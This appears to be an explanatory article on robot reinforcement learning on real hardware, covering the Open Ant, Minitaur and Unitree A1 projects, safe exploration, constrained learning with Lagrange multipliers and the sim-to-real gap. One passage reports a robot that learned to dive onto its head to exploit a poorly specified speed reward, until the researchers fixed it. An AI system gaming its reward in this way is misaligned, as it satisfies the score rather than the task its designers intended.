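# Robot reinforcement learning on real hardware without simulators, and how it is kept safe

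## What learning on hardware involves and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Roboticists use it to teach machines to walk, grasp and handle objects. Most train the robot in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and collide, then run the learned behaviour on the real machine. Others let the robot learn directly on its own hardware. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach back to a 1992 ball-on-a-beam experiment and a Sony robot dog that learned the parameters of its gait in 2004, and notes that relatively few studies use it even now.

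Learning on hardware is attractive because a simulation never matches the world exactly, as *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (Gupta, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) points out, and because building a new simulation for every task and every room can cost too much. However, a robot that learns on hardware makes all its mistakes in the physical world.

### One robot learning to walk

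The Open Ant is a good example for explaining the vocabulary because Lupu and colleagues designed it for researchers who know simulators but have never built a robot. It weighs 1.2 kg and has a round torso 15 cm across and four legs, each with one motor at the hip and one at the knee. Cables connect it to a wall socket and an ordinary computer, and an overhead webcam tracks its position.

The *state* is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings at a given moment. No robot can observe all of it, so it works from partial *observations*. Each of the ant's observations has 24 numbers: eight joint angles, eight joint speeds, six readings from a motion sensor in the torso, and two that give the direction of the goal relative to its heading. Each of its *actions* is a set of eight target positions, one per motor. The *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that maps observations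 to actions, and learning means changing that function.

The *reward* is the score. For the ant it is the distance gained in the right direction during one step:

rₜ = (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) · uₜ

where p is the robot's position on the floor and u an arrow of length one in the direction it should go. When the ant strays outside a circle of 30 cm radius, the arrow flips to point back at the centre. The flip looks like a detail, but it spares somebody the job of carrying the robot back to the start every few minutes. That job is a *reset*: returning the robot and its scene to a state from which it can try the task again. A simulator resets at no cost. On hardware a person does it (a *manual reset*), or engineers train a separate *reset policy* for the purpose, such as one that stands the robot up after a fall, or they arrange the task so that training continues with very few manual resets or none, which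 is *reset-free learning*.

The reward from a single step is a poor guide to an action's value, because a leg swing that gains nothing now may set up a long stride. Many algorithms therefore also learn a *critic*, which estimates the future reward from taking an action in a given state. Lupu and colleagues tried two such algorithms. SARSA(λ), a simple method several decades old, chose every half second among eight leg movements the researchers had designed in advance. It usually took the movement with the highest estimate, but chose at random in about a quarter of its decisions. It learned only from what its current policy was doing. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a neural-network method, stored up to a million past steps and trained on random batches of 256 of them. Reusing stored experience, whether from earlier policies or from people, is called *off-policy learning*, and it reduces the robot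 time needed. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2021), a review of Google's experience, estimates that the standard forms of methods without such reuse can need around ten times as many samples.

SARSA(λ) and SAC both started without a trained task policy and ran for five 80-minute trials. SARSA(λ) reached a slow but competent walk of 2 to 4 cm per second within about an hour in every trial, and SAC was also walking stably by the end of every trial.

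If engineers had an exact model of how the robot responds to commands, Ibarz and colleagues explain, they could compute good actions by planning. Reinforcement learning is for cases where they don't have one. The critic's value for an action the robot has never taken is a guess, and a policy that always followed the current guesses could settle on a weak shuffle and never find a better gait. So the learner has to *explore*, which includes trying actions at random. The SAC runs began with 2,000 random actions, which took about four minutes. The software's default was 5,000, and Lupu and colleagues reduced it partly because random actions could damage the robot. Some methods learn a *world model*, a neural network trained on the robot's own data to predict the results of actions, and try out some actions in its predictions, but the robot still has to move to collect the model's training data.

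### What breaks

Lupu and colleagues built the ant to withstand rough use, with large motors for its size and joints that cannot make parts of the body collide. But during development they still found holes in the feet, fractured hip covers, cracked leg housings and worn plastic gears. One leg broke in the middle of a learning run, though with 3D-printed parts the repair took less than ten minutes. On a cheaper version, the knee motors repeatedly triggered overheating warnings, and in a stress test with the joints stalled under a load, one of them shut down at 72 °C after about half an hour. Repeated walking also ground fine dust from the fibreboard floor, which changed the friction that the policy had been learning to use.

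Larger robots risk greater damage. Ibarz and colleagues list repeated falls, self-collisions, collisions with obstacles and jerky motion as the main dangers of exploring in the real world. Motion becomes jerky when exploration adds independent random noise to each command, which makes the joints shudder and can ruin gearboxes and actuators. Gradual wear is also a problem. In one of Google's grasping projects, finger wear reduced the best policy's performance by 5% within as few as 800 grasps, and Ibarz and colleagues have seen walking policies stop working after a few weeks because the robot had changed.

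The robot can also damage the objects it handles. *Leave no Trace* (2017), an early paper on learned resets, acknowledges that its method treats every manual reset as equally bad, even though a grasping robot that breaks a wine glass has done more harm than one that pushes a block out of reach.

The block out of reach is an example of a state the robot cannot leave without help. The ant got stuck when it wound itself up in its own cable, and the experimenter had to pause the run, untangle it and put it back in the circle. A robot can also get stuck on its back. The ant can walk upside down, but only with the full knee range of 70 degrees either way, and Lupu and colleagues had limited each knee to a range of 20 degrees for the SAC runs. Restricting a robot's actions makes exploration gentler, but it can also remove the movements the robot needs to recover.

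Injury to people is the most serious of these harms and the one on which these works offer the least data. Experiments with a 1.2 kg ant robot in an arena, for example, provide little evidence about it either way. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn that a policy that behaves differently on the machine than it did in simulation can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. Gupta and colleagues, who left a robot hand to train overnight without human involvement, say that safety around people remains an unsolved problem.

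### Three aims that all go by the name of safety

The obvious way to discourage falls is to subtract points for them. Ibarz and colleagues found this hard in practice, since somebody has to tune the size of the penalty against the reward. They recommend a constrained problem, with safety kept in a separate account. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write it in the usual form. Alongside the reward r there is a cost c, for instance 1 whenever the torso hits the ground and 0 otherwise. For a policy π, let

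R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] and C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

be the expected totals over a run. The letter E stands for the average over chance, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later events count for less. The task is then to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a safety budget. (A common way to solve it, the Lagrange multiplier method, turns the constraint back into a penalty and adjusts the weight automatically.) For walking robots Ibarz and colleagues put limits on how far the body may roll and pitch. A robot that stays within them stays upright, but limits that are too tight leave it little room to explore, and learning slows.

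The formula doesn't specify which policy has to respect the budget, which causes a good deal of confusion. The weakest requirement is that the final policy be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) observes that many methods for constrained problems produce a safe or nearly safe final policy but violate the constraints during training. Those violations are harmless in a simulator but cause damage on hardware.

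A stronger aim is to have few violations during training. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) uses a *safety critic* for this, which in general is a learned estimate of how likely, or how soon, an action is to lead to a violation. The paper proves that the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, provided the tolerated risk shrinks on a set schedule. Training for a hundred times as many steps then raises the upper bound on failures only tenfold. The bound also depends on the number of possible states and actions, which is infinite for a robot whose joints move continuously, so for such a robot the theorem is encouraging but doesn't give a number to plan with.

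The strictest aim is to have no violations during training. Wendl and colleagues state this as C(π) ≤ d for the policy used in every episode, including the first. The theoretical literature usually calls this *safe exploration*. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) uses the term for satisfying the constraints throughout learning, and adds that this restricts exploration and requires more accurate estimates. The learner also needs knowledge it cannot collect for itself, because before its first fall it has no data on falling. The zero-violation result in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) assumes that the learner already has a policy known to be strictly safe. If the learner knows only that such a policy exists, the paper guarantees a bounded amount of violation instead. *Safety Representations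 for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) says that for methods built on deep neural networks, it is typically impossible to guarantee that no unsafe policy is ever run during training.

A *constraint violation* in the laboratory is an event, such as a fall, a collision or a spill, but in the theorems it is often an expected cost above the budget. If the budget is greater than zero, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still let the robot fall now and then. The proofs also usually hold only with high probability. For both reasons, a robot can be damaged even when a theorem guarantees zero violations.

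### How the 2016 agenda framed the problem

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which described safe exploration as arguably the most studied of the several research problems it set out. The paper defines exploration as taking actions that do not look best on current information. The learner therefore does not understand their consequences well, and in the physical world these may include destroying itself or getting stuck. Standard exploration rules choose actions at random or treat the unknown as promising, and neither includes a way to avoid danger. A cleverer learner that follows one coherent plan for a long time could do more harm than one that explores at random if the plan is bad.

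Engineers often hard-code rules to avoid dangerous behavior. For example, a helicopter that uses reinforcement learning can be programmed to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. According to the paper, this approach works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but it may not be enough for agents in more complex settings. The paper lists six broader remedies.

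Two of these approaches change what the learner optimises or where it starts. The learner can use a criterion that gives rare disasters more weight than an average would, or it can start from expert demonstrations and deviate from them only by a limited amount. Demonstrations are one source of what was later called a *prior policy*, a policy available before training on hardware starts, which can also come from old data, hand design or simulation. Three more approaches restrict exploration. Bounded exploration lets the agent explore inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, as when a quadcopter flies high above the ground. Trusted policy oversight permits only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. It resembles the *recovery policy*, which takes control when the learner nears a violation and steers back to safe states. Human oversight has a person check risky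 actions. On hardware it takes the form of an *intervention*, in which a person, or a program in the person's place, overrides the learner's action during training. A problem with human oversight, noted in the 2016 paper, is that the agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for anyone to check.

The remaining remedy is to explore in simulation, which reduces the chances of a catastrophe in the real world. But according to the paper, some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures complex situations perfectly. The paper, published in 2016, proposed learning about danger in simulation and then exploring conservatively outside it, but it had no experiment to support this proposal.

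### Why the simulator is wrong where it matters

*Sim-to-real transfer* means training a policy in a simulator and then running it on the physical robot. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued for using it to teach robots to walk, because simulation is faster and cheaper than training on hardware, where every fall can damage the robot. But when they ran a policy that had learned to walk in their first, unimproved simulator, the real robot fell immediately.

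Researchers use the terms "reality gap" and "sim-to-real gap" to cover two different quantities. Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" for the difference between the simulator and the real world, both in how things move and in what the sensors report, and "performance gap" for the difference in one policy's score between the two. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines the sim-to-real gap as that difference in score. The distinction matters in practice because a crude simulator can still produce a policy that works, if the policy tolerates the simulator's errors.

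Researchers have not settled which modelling error does the most harm. In experiments with legged robots, Ibarz and colleagues found that the main causes were the behaviour of the motors and the simulation's omission of latency, the delay between a sensor reading and the action based on it. Contact is another major source of error. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that when a foot meets the floor, the materials deform, the friction changes with speed, and the contact can switch between sticking, slipping and letting go. Simulators replace all this with contact at single points, simplified friction laws or imaginary springs, because anything better takes too long to compute. Tan and colleagues point out that a slight discrepancy at a change of contact can make the motions of the simulated and real robots diverge.

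Soft materials add a second difficulty, because most robot simulators assume rigid bodies, and a rigid floor does not sink, shift or hold a footprint. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, lists soft materials, multiple simultaneous contacts, varying friction and rolling resistance among the things that most physics engines sacrifice for speed. Simulated cloth may pass through the gripper, and *SimWeaver* (2026) notes that a real robot typically cannot carry out a motion that depended on such an error. Workarounds are solving some of these problems. *SimWeaver* switches off the cloth's collisions with itself in a small zone around the gripper jaws, and reports no measurable loss in transfer to real robots.

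The gap between simulation and hardware affected the ant robot even on a hard floor, which is easy to walk on. Lupu and colleagues trained ten policies in their simulator, with simulated speeds between 13 and 23 cm per second, and ran them on the robot. All ten walked in roughly the right direction, which was a good result for the simulator, but the best policy in simulation came sixth on hardware. In earlier attempts, training had found policies that slid forward in simulation by jittering the feet very fast, which the real robot could not reproduce. Choosing a policy, a setting or a safety method by its simulated score therefore risks picking one that works less well on the real robot.

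### Four ways a simulator enters anyway

A project that describes itself as real-world learning may still have used a simulator, and it matters a good deal for what.

1. Pretraining the task policy. The robot starts on hardware with a walk or a grasp that it practised in simulation. At the far end of this use nothing remains to learn on the machine, as with the gaits of Tan and colleagues, which ran on their robot without further training. The clumsiest and most dangerous phase of exploration then happens where nothing can break.

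2. Training a reset or recovery component. The task policy may start from scratch on hardware while the policy that stands the robot up, or the one that takes over near danger, comes from a simulator. The method of Wendl and colleagues falls back on a conservative policy, which can come from old data or from simulation. "From scratch" is then true of the task and false of the safety equipment.

3. Tuning settings before the hardware run. A learning algorithm has many adjustable numbers, and bad values mean hours of useless flailing. Lupu and colleagues chose those for SARSA(λ) by running 100 configurations with ten random seeds each in simulation, and checked two changes to SAC across 30 simulated seeds. At the 80 minutes of one of their hardware trials, those thousand SARSA(λ) runs would have kept a single ant busy for 55 days and nights, with all the wear that implies. Ibarz and colleagues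 also recommend working out the reward and the settings in simulation first.

4. Comparing methods or counting failures. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, the research paper behind the account by Gupta and colleagues, used a simulated object-moving task to find out which combinations of resets, rewards and camera input defeat the learner, and trained a real three-fingered hand with the resulting system. The safety evidence can come entirely from this source. *SafeExplorer* (2026) aims to make training on physical robots safer, yet every fall it prevents is a simulated one. The paper says so openly, leaves the move to hardware for later, and adds that complete safety would still take hardware safety mechanisms, human supervision, emergency stops and formal validation.

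The four uses of simulation affect risk differently. Pretraining moves dangerous exploration off the robot, while a recovery component developed in simulation leaves that exploration on the robot but adds protection. Tuning in simulation avoids failed attempts on the robot before the successful one, so a published training time of one hour can be accurate yet omit most of the trial and error. Comparison in simulation also spares the robot, but any errors in how the simulator models contact affect the fall count, since falls mostly involve contact.

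## The Minitaur robot that learned to walk with few manual resets

The Minitaur is a four-legged robot about 60 cm long and 7 kg in weight. Each leg has two motors and swings only forwards and backwards. Researchers at Google and university colleagues taught it to walk from scratch on hardware in 2018 and again in 2020. The first attempt worked, but a person had to keep picking the robot up. The second removed most of that labour. Its safety method was partly meant to reduce interruptions, since every fall stops training until someone or something stands the robot up again.

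### Two hours of training, with a person on hand

Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught the Minitaur a stable gait in about two hours. The robot made roughly 400 attempts of at most ten seconds each, for a total of 160,000 control steps. By the end it walked at 0.32 m per second, similar to the speed of the manufacturer's controller. It recovered from pushes in all ten tests and could step down stairs, though it had trained only on a flat floor. To the authors' knowledge, this was the first time deep reinforcement learning had been used to teach a four-legged robot to walk on hardware without pretraining in simulation.

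The researchers used a version of SAC, the off-policy method that also trained the ant. SAC adds a bonus for randomness to the reward to keep the robot exploring, and its results depend heavily on the size of that bonus. In simulation, the standard version needed a setting about a hundred times larger for the Minitaur than for the usual test problems. The researchers estimated that searching for the right value would take about ten times as much data, which on hardware would turn two hours into twenty. So they specified how random the policy should be on average and let training adjust the bonus to match. They used simulated test problems and a simulated Minitaur to check this method and help with tuning, but transferred no policy from either to the robot.

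The robot had few protections. The researchers set the motor controllers to respond softly, smoothed the commands for the first 50 attempts, and subtracted fixed penalties from the reward when the body rolled or the front legs folded underneath it. Beyond that, the robot relied on a person to step in whenever it fell or ran out of floor. The floor was 5 m long, according to Ibarz and colleagues, so the robot would cross it in about 16 seconds at its final speed. They also report that the researchers stopped collecting data because carrying the robot to its starting point had begun to hurt their backs.

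It isn't clear exactly how many times the researchers carried the robot, because the 2020 paper gives the number of manual resets as about a hundred in one place and as hundreds in others. Jie Tan, a co-author of both papers, told MIT Technology Review that it was hundreds, and admitted, "Initially I didn't think about that." Haarnoja and colleagues did list the method's dependence on manual resets among the main remaining problems, along with its lack of a safety layer that would allow it to train bigger robots.

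### Choosing the direction that leads back

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), Ha, Xu and colleagues first addressed the need to carry the robot back to its training area. A robot that practises only forward walking will eventually leave the area if it succeeds. Their robot practises walking in several directions, and a simple scheduler chooses the next one.

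The reward for each direction has the same form:

r = w₁ · (distance forwards) + w₂ · (distance sideways) + w₃ · (change of heading) − 0.001 · (jerkiness)²

The three weights define the task. Walking forward has weights (1, 0, 0), walking backward (−1, 0, 0), and turning left (0, 0, 0.5). "Forward" means the direction the robot faced when the attempt began, so the task is the same wherever the robot is standing.

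When there are two tasks, walking forward and walking backward, the system chooses one at the start of each attempt. It uses motion capture to find the robot's position and heading, then has the robot practise walking forward if the centre of the training area is in front of it, or backward if the centre is behind. When the attempt ends, the system chooses again from wherever the robot has stopped. With four tasks, it divides the surroundings into four sectors instead of two.

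Alternating between forward and backward attempts would not work, because the robot may learn one direction faster than the other. If it moved half a metre per forward attempt and 10 cm per backward attempt, it would eventually walk off the edge. To prevent this, the scheduler would assign several backward attempts in a row.

The method assumes that each task has an opposite and that a half-trained policy moves the robot in roughly the right direction most of the time. The second assumption matters less early in training, because a robot that can't walk yet doesn't travel far from the centre. Ha and colleagues found that after 10 to 20 attempts, the robot usually moved at least a centimetre in the desired direction by pushing its body along. The main exception was in the corners of the area, where it sometimes got stuck.

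A robot that walks well can also cross the boundary within a single attempt, so the system ends the attempt early when the robot is near the edge and still heading outwards. The critic should learn to expect no further reward after a fall, but a stop at the edge doesn't mean the walking failed. For these stops, Ha and colleagues therefore count the reward the robot could have expected if there had been more floor.

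The researchers estimated that without the scheduler, the robot would have left the training area 40 times in one session on hardware. In simulations with areas of three sizes, scheduling cut exits to between 5% and 10% of the number with a single task. Robot arms can use the same idea with pairs of manipulation tasks that undo each other. The scheduler's main practical drawback here is that it needs motion capture. Chelsea Finn, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the work, pointed out to MIT Technology Review that a robot outside the laboratory would have no such system overhead to track its position.

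### A constraint on tilting, and the multiplier that enforces it

Ha and colleagues wanted above all to prevent falls forwards and backwards, which can easily damage the Minitaur's motors. They limited how far the torso may tilt: 15 degrees in pitch (nose up or down) and 30 degrees in roll (to either side). The constraint function measures how much room is left before the nearer limit:

f = min( 15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll| )

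A positive f means the robot is within both limits, and a negative f means it is beyond at least one. The average of f must be at least zero. This is the constrained problem from the previous section with the sign reversed, because f measures a safety margin, whereas c measured a cost.

A *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, makes the constraint part of the score, so the policy now maximises the reward plus λ times f. The value of λ changes during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, explains the multiplier as a penalty for violating the constraint, which rises when the policy is over its limit and can fall once the policy is safe.

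Training repeats three steps:

1. Update two critics from stored experience. One estimates future reward, as usual. The other estimates the future values of f. It resembles a safety critic, except that it predicts a tilt margin instead of the likelihood of a fall.
2. Shift the policy towards actions with a high value of (reward critic) + λ · (margin critic).
3. Change the multiplier by λ ← λ − η · (average f in the batch), where η is a small step size and λ may not drop below zero.

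Suppose the robot is pitched forward by 20 degrees and rolled by 10. The pitch margin is 15 − 20 = −5 and the roll margin is 30 − 10 = 20, so f, the smaller of the two, is −5. Because the pitch is beyond its limit, the update raises the multiplier λ. If λ is 0.38 and η is 0.01 (both invented for the example), the new λ is 0.38 + 0.05 = 0.43.

The change in λ can determine whether training favours a lunge or a short step. Suppose the reward critic gives the lunge 10 and the short step 8, while the margin critic gives them −4 and +1. At λ = 0.38, the lunge scores 10 − 1.52 = 8.48 and the short step scores 8 + 0.38 = 8.38, so training favours the lunge. At λ = 0.43, the lunge scores 8.28 and the short step 8.43, so training favours the short step.

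If the robot is pitched by 3 degrees and rolled by 6, then f = min(12, 24) = 12. A batch of only such states would lower the multiplier λ from 0.38 to 0.26, and training would favor the lunge again. λ settles only if the policy keeps the robot close to the limit on average.

Ha and colleagues took this method from the earlier work, which already used a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the bonus for randomness automatically. Their 2020 system uses two multipliers at once, one for randomness and one for tilt.

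### Protection that the robot did not learn

The constraint makes falls rarer, but Ha and colleagues say some are inevitable because most reinforcement learning methods need failures to learn from. They supported the learner with hand-designed equipment and code.

A low-pass filter smooths the motor commands by weakening changes faster than about 5 cycles per second, so the motors receive less of the jitter from random exploration. The gait learned in 2018 had a rhythm of about 2 cycles per second, so the filter should leave a similar walk largely intact.

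The robot's power and data cables kept wrapping around it when it turned, much as the ant's did. The researchers hung them from a 1.2 m rod, 2.5 m above the floor. One end of the rod is hinged halfway along the training area, and the other swings to follow the robot.

Ha and colleagues wrote a controller that stands the robot up after a fall. It follows a few fixed rules, pushing with the leg on the fallen side or changing the leg angles until the robot rolls back onto its feet. At first, the motors were too weak to pull the legs out from under the body in some positions, and the effort could overheat them. The team fixed a cardboard box under the torso, which holds the fallen robot off the floor and leaves the legs room to move. They say the controller was easy to design for such a simple robot, but they would have preferred a learned one. Other projects train stand-up policies in simulation.

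The robot could not have trained with "zero manual resets" without this controller. In one session of about 135 attempts on flat ground, it fell 16 times and flipped onto its back 33 times, and the controller stood it up all 49 times. This saved a person from having to do it, but the motors and legs still went through every fall.

### Floor, mattress and doormats

The robot learned to walk forward and backward on three surfaces.

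| Surface | Training area | Control steps | Time | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | 5 × 2 m | about 60,000 | about 1.5 hours | none in most runs, a small number in the others |
| Memory-foam mattress, 4 cm thick | 1.85 × 1.3 m | 200,000 | a few hours | 20 to 30 |
| Rubber doormats with crevices | 2.4 × 2.4 m | 150,000 | a few hours | 20 to 30 |

On the flat floor, the robot therefore learned two gaits in less time than the 2018 system needed for one, and with fewer than half the steps. Ha and colleagues attribute the improvement to more frequent learning, since the new system updates its networks at every control step, while the old one collected data and trained on separate machines. The constraint and the scheduler don't explain this improvement. In a longer session of 320,000 steps, the robot also learned to turn left and right, and the researchers could then steer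 it with a game controller.

The results on the mattress and the doormats support training on hardware more strongly than those on the flat floor. Both surfaces are extremely difficult to model, and the robot could not walk on either with a policy trained on the floor. When it trained on each surface, it learned a gait that suited that surface. It lifted its feet higher on the mattress, and on the doormats its forward policy often let it shake a leg free from a crevice.

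The extra resets came mostly from the smaller training areas. The mattress is only about three times as long as the robot, which leaves the scheduler very little room to correct a bad attempt. The stand-up controller also sometimes failed when a foot was stuck firmly in a crevice, because it is designed for legs that are free to move. Somebody then had to pull the foot out.

### Counting falls in simulation

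The paper's main evidence on safety comes from a physics simulator, where a robot trained with the constraint fell about 40 times, far less often than one trained without it. Ha and colleagues made this comparison in simulation, with 150,000 steps per run and five random seeds, so that they could gather statistics without breaking anything. They stress that the simulated runs were for analysis only and contributed no data to the training on hardware.

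Ha and colleagues also simulated the older approach of subtracting a fixed penalty for tilting. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot fell only about 10 times, a quarter as often as with the multiplier. A weight of 100 kept the robot safe but reduced its reward. A well-chosen fixed penalty was the safest option tested, but they still recommend the multiplier.

Their reason is that someone has to find the best weight, 1, by trying different values. In a simulator this takes a few more overnight runs, but on a robot each value takes hours of training, and with a weight near zero the robot would fall about as often as with no constraint at all. One such trial would cancel out the 30 falls that the best weight saves. The multiplier finds a tolerable weight during a single training run. The researchers still had to pick the angles, 15 and 30 degrees, but it's much easier to judge a sensible angle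 by looking at a robot than to guess how many points to deduct for a tilt.

Another option is to tune the penalty in simulation and use the result on hardware. This may well work for a flat floor, but there is less reason to trust the tuned penalty on a mattress that nobody can model accurately.

Ibarz and colleagues also argue that constraints don't affect learning while the policy satisfies them, so safety and reward don't interfere. In the formulas above, this is strictly true only when λ has dropped to zero. At any higher value, the policy is still rewarded for staying more upright than the constraint requires.

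The paper doesn't show how many falls the constraint prevented on the real Minitaur, because it includes no hardware run without the constraint. The real session had 49 falls and flips in about 60,000 steps, while the simulated runs had about 40 falls in 150,000, so the real rate was about three times as high. Some of the difference probably comes from the length of the runs, since a short run consists largely of the early phase, when the robot falls more often. Even so, the simulated count of 40 is a poor predictor of the number of falls on hardware.

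### An average limit, learned from falls

Ha and colleagues require f to be non-negative only on average. If f is −5 in half the states of a batch, because the robot is beyond its pitch limit, and 12 in the other half, the average is 3.5. The multiplier then goes down despite the violations. The robot would stay upright if it stayed within the tilt limits, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

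The constraint is also weakest at the start, when the robot falls most easily. The margin critic begins with random values and has to learn from experience which movements lead to a dangerous tilt, and the multiplier rises only after tilts have happened. Nothing checks a command before the motors carry it out, so if the policy picks the lunge, the robot performs it, and the constraint affects only later updates. Methods that intervene at the moment of danger need a recovery policy or a person.

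Later work has also found problems further into training. Once the policy is safe, the multiplier falls. The reward can then pull the policy back over the limit, so that it swings between safe and unsafe behaviour, as Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) explain in *SGPC*. The delay makes this worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the penalty is first too weak to prevent violations and then so strong that the policy becomes overcautious. One remedy, borrowed from control engineering, makes the multiplier respond to the size and trend of the current violation as well as to accumulated past violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) develops a more elaborate controller of this kind and reports smaller swings, though only in simulation. *Safe Planning and Policy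 Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) states that SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, the combination used on the Minitaur, has no formal guarantees.

The Minitaur could tolerate its falls because it is light and low to the ground, and had a cardboard box to land on. Haarnoja and colleagues were thinking of much bigger robots, such as the four-legged ANYmal, when they wrote that their system lacked a safety layer. If a robot of that size had to learn by falling, it would need to fall far less often or have something to catch it.

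## Learning to walk in twenty minutes, and in an hour with a learned world model

The Unitree A1 is a four-legged robot with three motors per leg, one more than the Minitaur, so its legs can also move sideways and its policy has to control twelve joints. Two teams at the University of California, Berkeley, taught a physical A1 to walk, using different methods to reduce training time on the robot. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) trained the critic many times on stored experience, and the robot walked after about 20 minutes. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained a world model and improved the policy on the model's predictions. Its robot took about an hour, but it started on its back, so it also had to learn to roll over and stand up.

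### Twenty critic updates for every action

The A1 in *A Walk in the Park* received new joint targets 20 times a second. SAC, the off-policy method that trained the Minitaur, normally updates its critic once for each step the robot takes. Smith and colleagues updated the critic 20 times per step on stored experience, then updated the policy once. Raising the number of updates per step, called the *update-to-data ratio*, takes more computation but less robot time, which is harder to get.

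Raising the ratio alone has a drawback, because the critic learns partly from its own guesses. Its target for each step is

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the robot has just received and Q(s′, a′) is the critic's current estimate for the next state and action. Suppose an action is really worth 5 and the critic puts it at 8. The policy shifts towards the action because of the high estimate, and the 8 also enters the target for the step before, so the error spreads. Twenty updates on a small amount of data can spread it a long way before the robot tries the action and corrects the guess.

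Regularising or normalising a network makes such errors less likely. Smith and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in simulation. Plain SAC with 20 updates per step needed roughly 30,000 steps to reach the target speed, or about half an hour of robot time. REDQ, which trains a large group of critics and uses the lowest estimate from a random few, needed about 5,000 fewer. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, worked about as well as REDQ. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, worked better than both. The researchers concluded that using some such technique matters more than which one is used. For the robot they favoured DroQ, which combines dropout with layer normalisation and needs less computation than REDQ.

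Even so, 20 critic updates per action at 20 actions a second require 400 updates a second. The team's best program in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, could support only 7.5 actions a second. Their final version, in JAX, a library that compiles the calculations into faster code, ran 2,400 updates a second. The robot could therefore learn between actions instead of waiting until the end of an attempt, which made learning faster and more stable in simulation. The program ran on a laptop, so the researchers could take the robot outdoors.

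### A narrow range of joint targets

*A Walk in the Park* restricted the policy's target joint angles to within 0.2 of a default crouch for one joint in each leg and within 0.4 for the other two. These figures are probably in radians, the usual unit, which would make the limits about 11 and 23 degrees in either direction. A robot that moves its legs at random within this range shuffles and wobbles, but it can't swing a leg over its back.

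Restricting the joint range made learning possible as well as gentler. In simulation, a robot with its full joint range made no progress, while one with the narrow range learned steadily and reached the target speed. The pose at the centre of the range also mattered. The researchers began with the pose they had used in the simulator, but after early trials on hardware they bent the legs further, because the real robot failed less often from a lower crouch.

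They also had to set the damping, which determines how strongly the motor controller resists fast joint movement. In simulation, a damping of 1 made the robot unstable and 20 kept it from reaching the target speed, so they used 10.

### Five surfaces, and no count of falls

Smith and colleagues trained the robot four times on a hard floor covered with dense foam tiles for protection. They also trained it on a memory-foam mattress, on bark mulch about 30 cm deep, on a lawn, and on a sloping dirt trail with roots and pebbles. It learned to walk on every surface within roughly 20,000 steps. That is about 17 minutes of data, or 20 minutes in total, including the time spent standing the robot up and turning it round.

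Each run began with 1,000 random actions, which took about a minute. On the foam-covered floor, the robot then mostly shuffled slowly backwards. After 5 minutes it could inch forward, and after 10 it took large steps but could not keep its balance. By 15 minutes it was walking more cautiously. On the mulch, the random actions dug the robot into the bark, and it had to learn to kick its front legs up to pull itself out. On the mattress, its feet kept catching on the fabric cover.

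The paper plots the robot's speed for every run but doesn't report how many times the robot fell. It notes only that falls were much less frequent on the mattress than on the solid floor. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to repeat the method on a more fragile machine, because they can't tell whether the robot fell five times or fifty during the 20 minutes of learning.

The gait was also slow. *Grow Your Limits* (Smith, Cao and Levine, 2023), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, puts its top speed below 0.1 m per second, less than a third of what the Minitaur reached in 2018. The A1's real speed may have been higher, since its onboard estimator consistently underestimated it.

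### The reward that made the robot dive

The A1 earned a full point per step for moving forward at one to two times the target speed and less outside that range, and it lost points for turning. At first, Smith and colleagues measured forward speed in the robot's own frame, along the line from its tail to its head, and in early hardware experiments the robot learned to dive forward onto its head.

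The reward measured speed along the line from the robot's tail to its head, so the robot could score by falling nose-first. Suppose it tips nose-down by 30 degrees and drops vertically at 1 m per second. Its speed along that line is 1 × sin 30° = 0.5 m per second, although it hasn't covered any ground, and a steeper dive would score higher. The researchers fixed this by projecting the forward speed onto the ground plane, so that the reward is for movement parallel to the floor.

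Mistakes like this are common in reinforcement learning. In a simulator they waste an afternoon, but a real robot keeps falling on its head until somebody works out why. None of the protections in the previous section would have removed the cause. A limit on tilt might have made the dives rarer, but the reward would still have encouraged them.

When the robot strayed towards the edge of the training area, a person picked it up and moved it while training continued. The researchers had programmed the software to set the reward to zero when no foot was touching the ground, so the robot could not earn points for being carried forward.

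### What "no simulated samples" leaves out

Smith and colleagues trained their walking policy from scratch on the robot, so their table of training data from nine walking projects accurately lists zero simulated samples for it. But they used the physics simulator MuJoCo to set the damping, test the joint range and compare learning methods, with ten random seeds for each setting. Comparing the six versions of the algorithm on the real A1 would alone have taken 20 hours, at 20 minutes a run.

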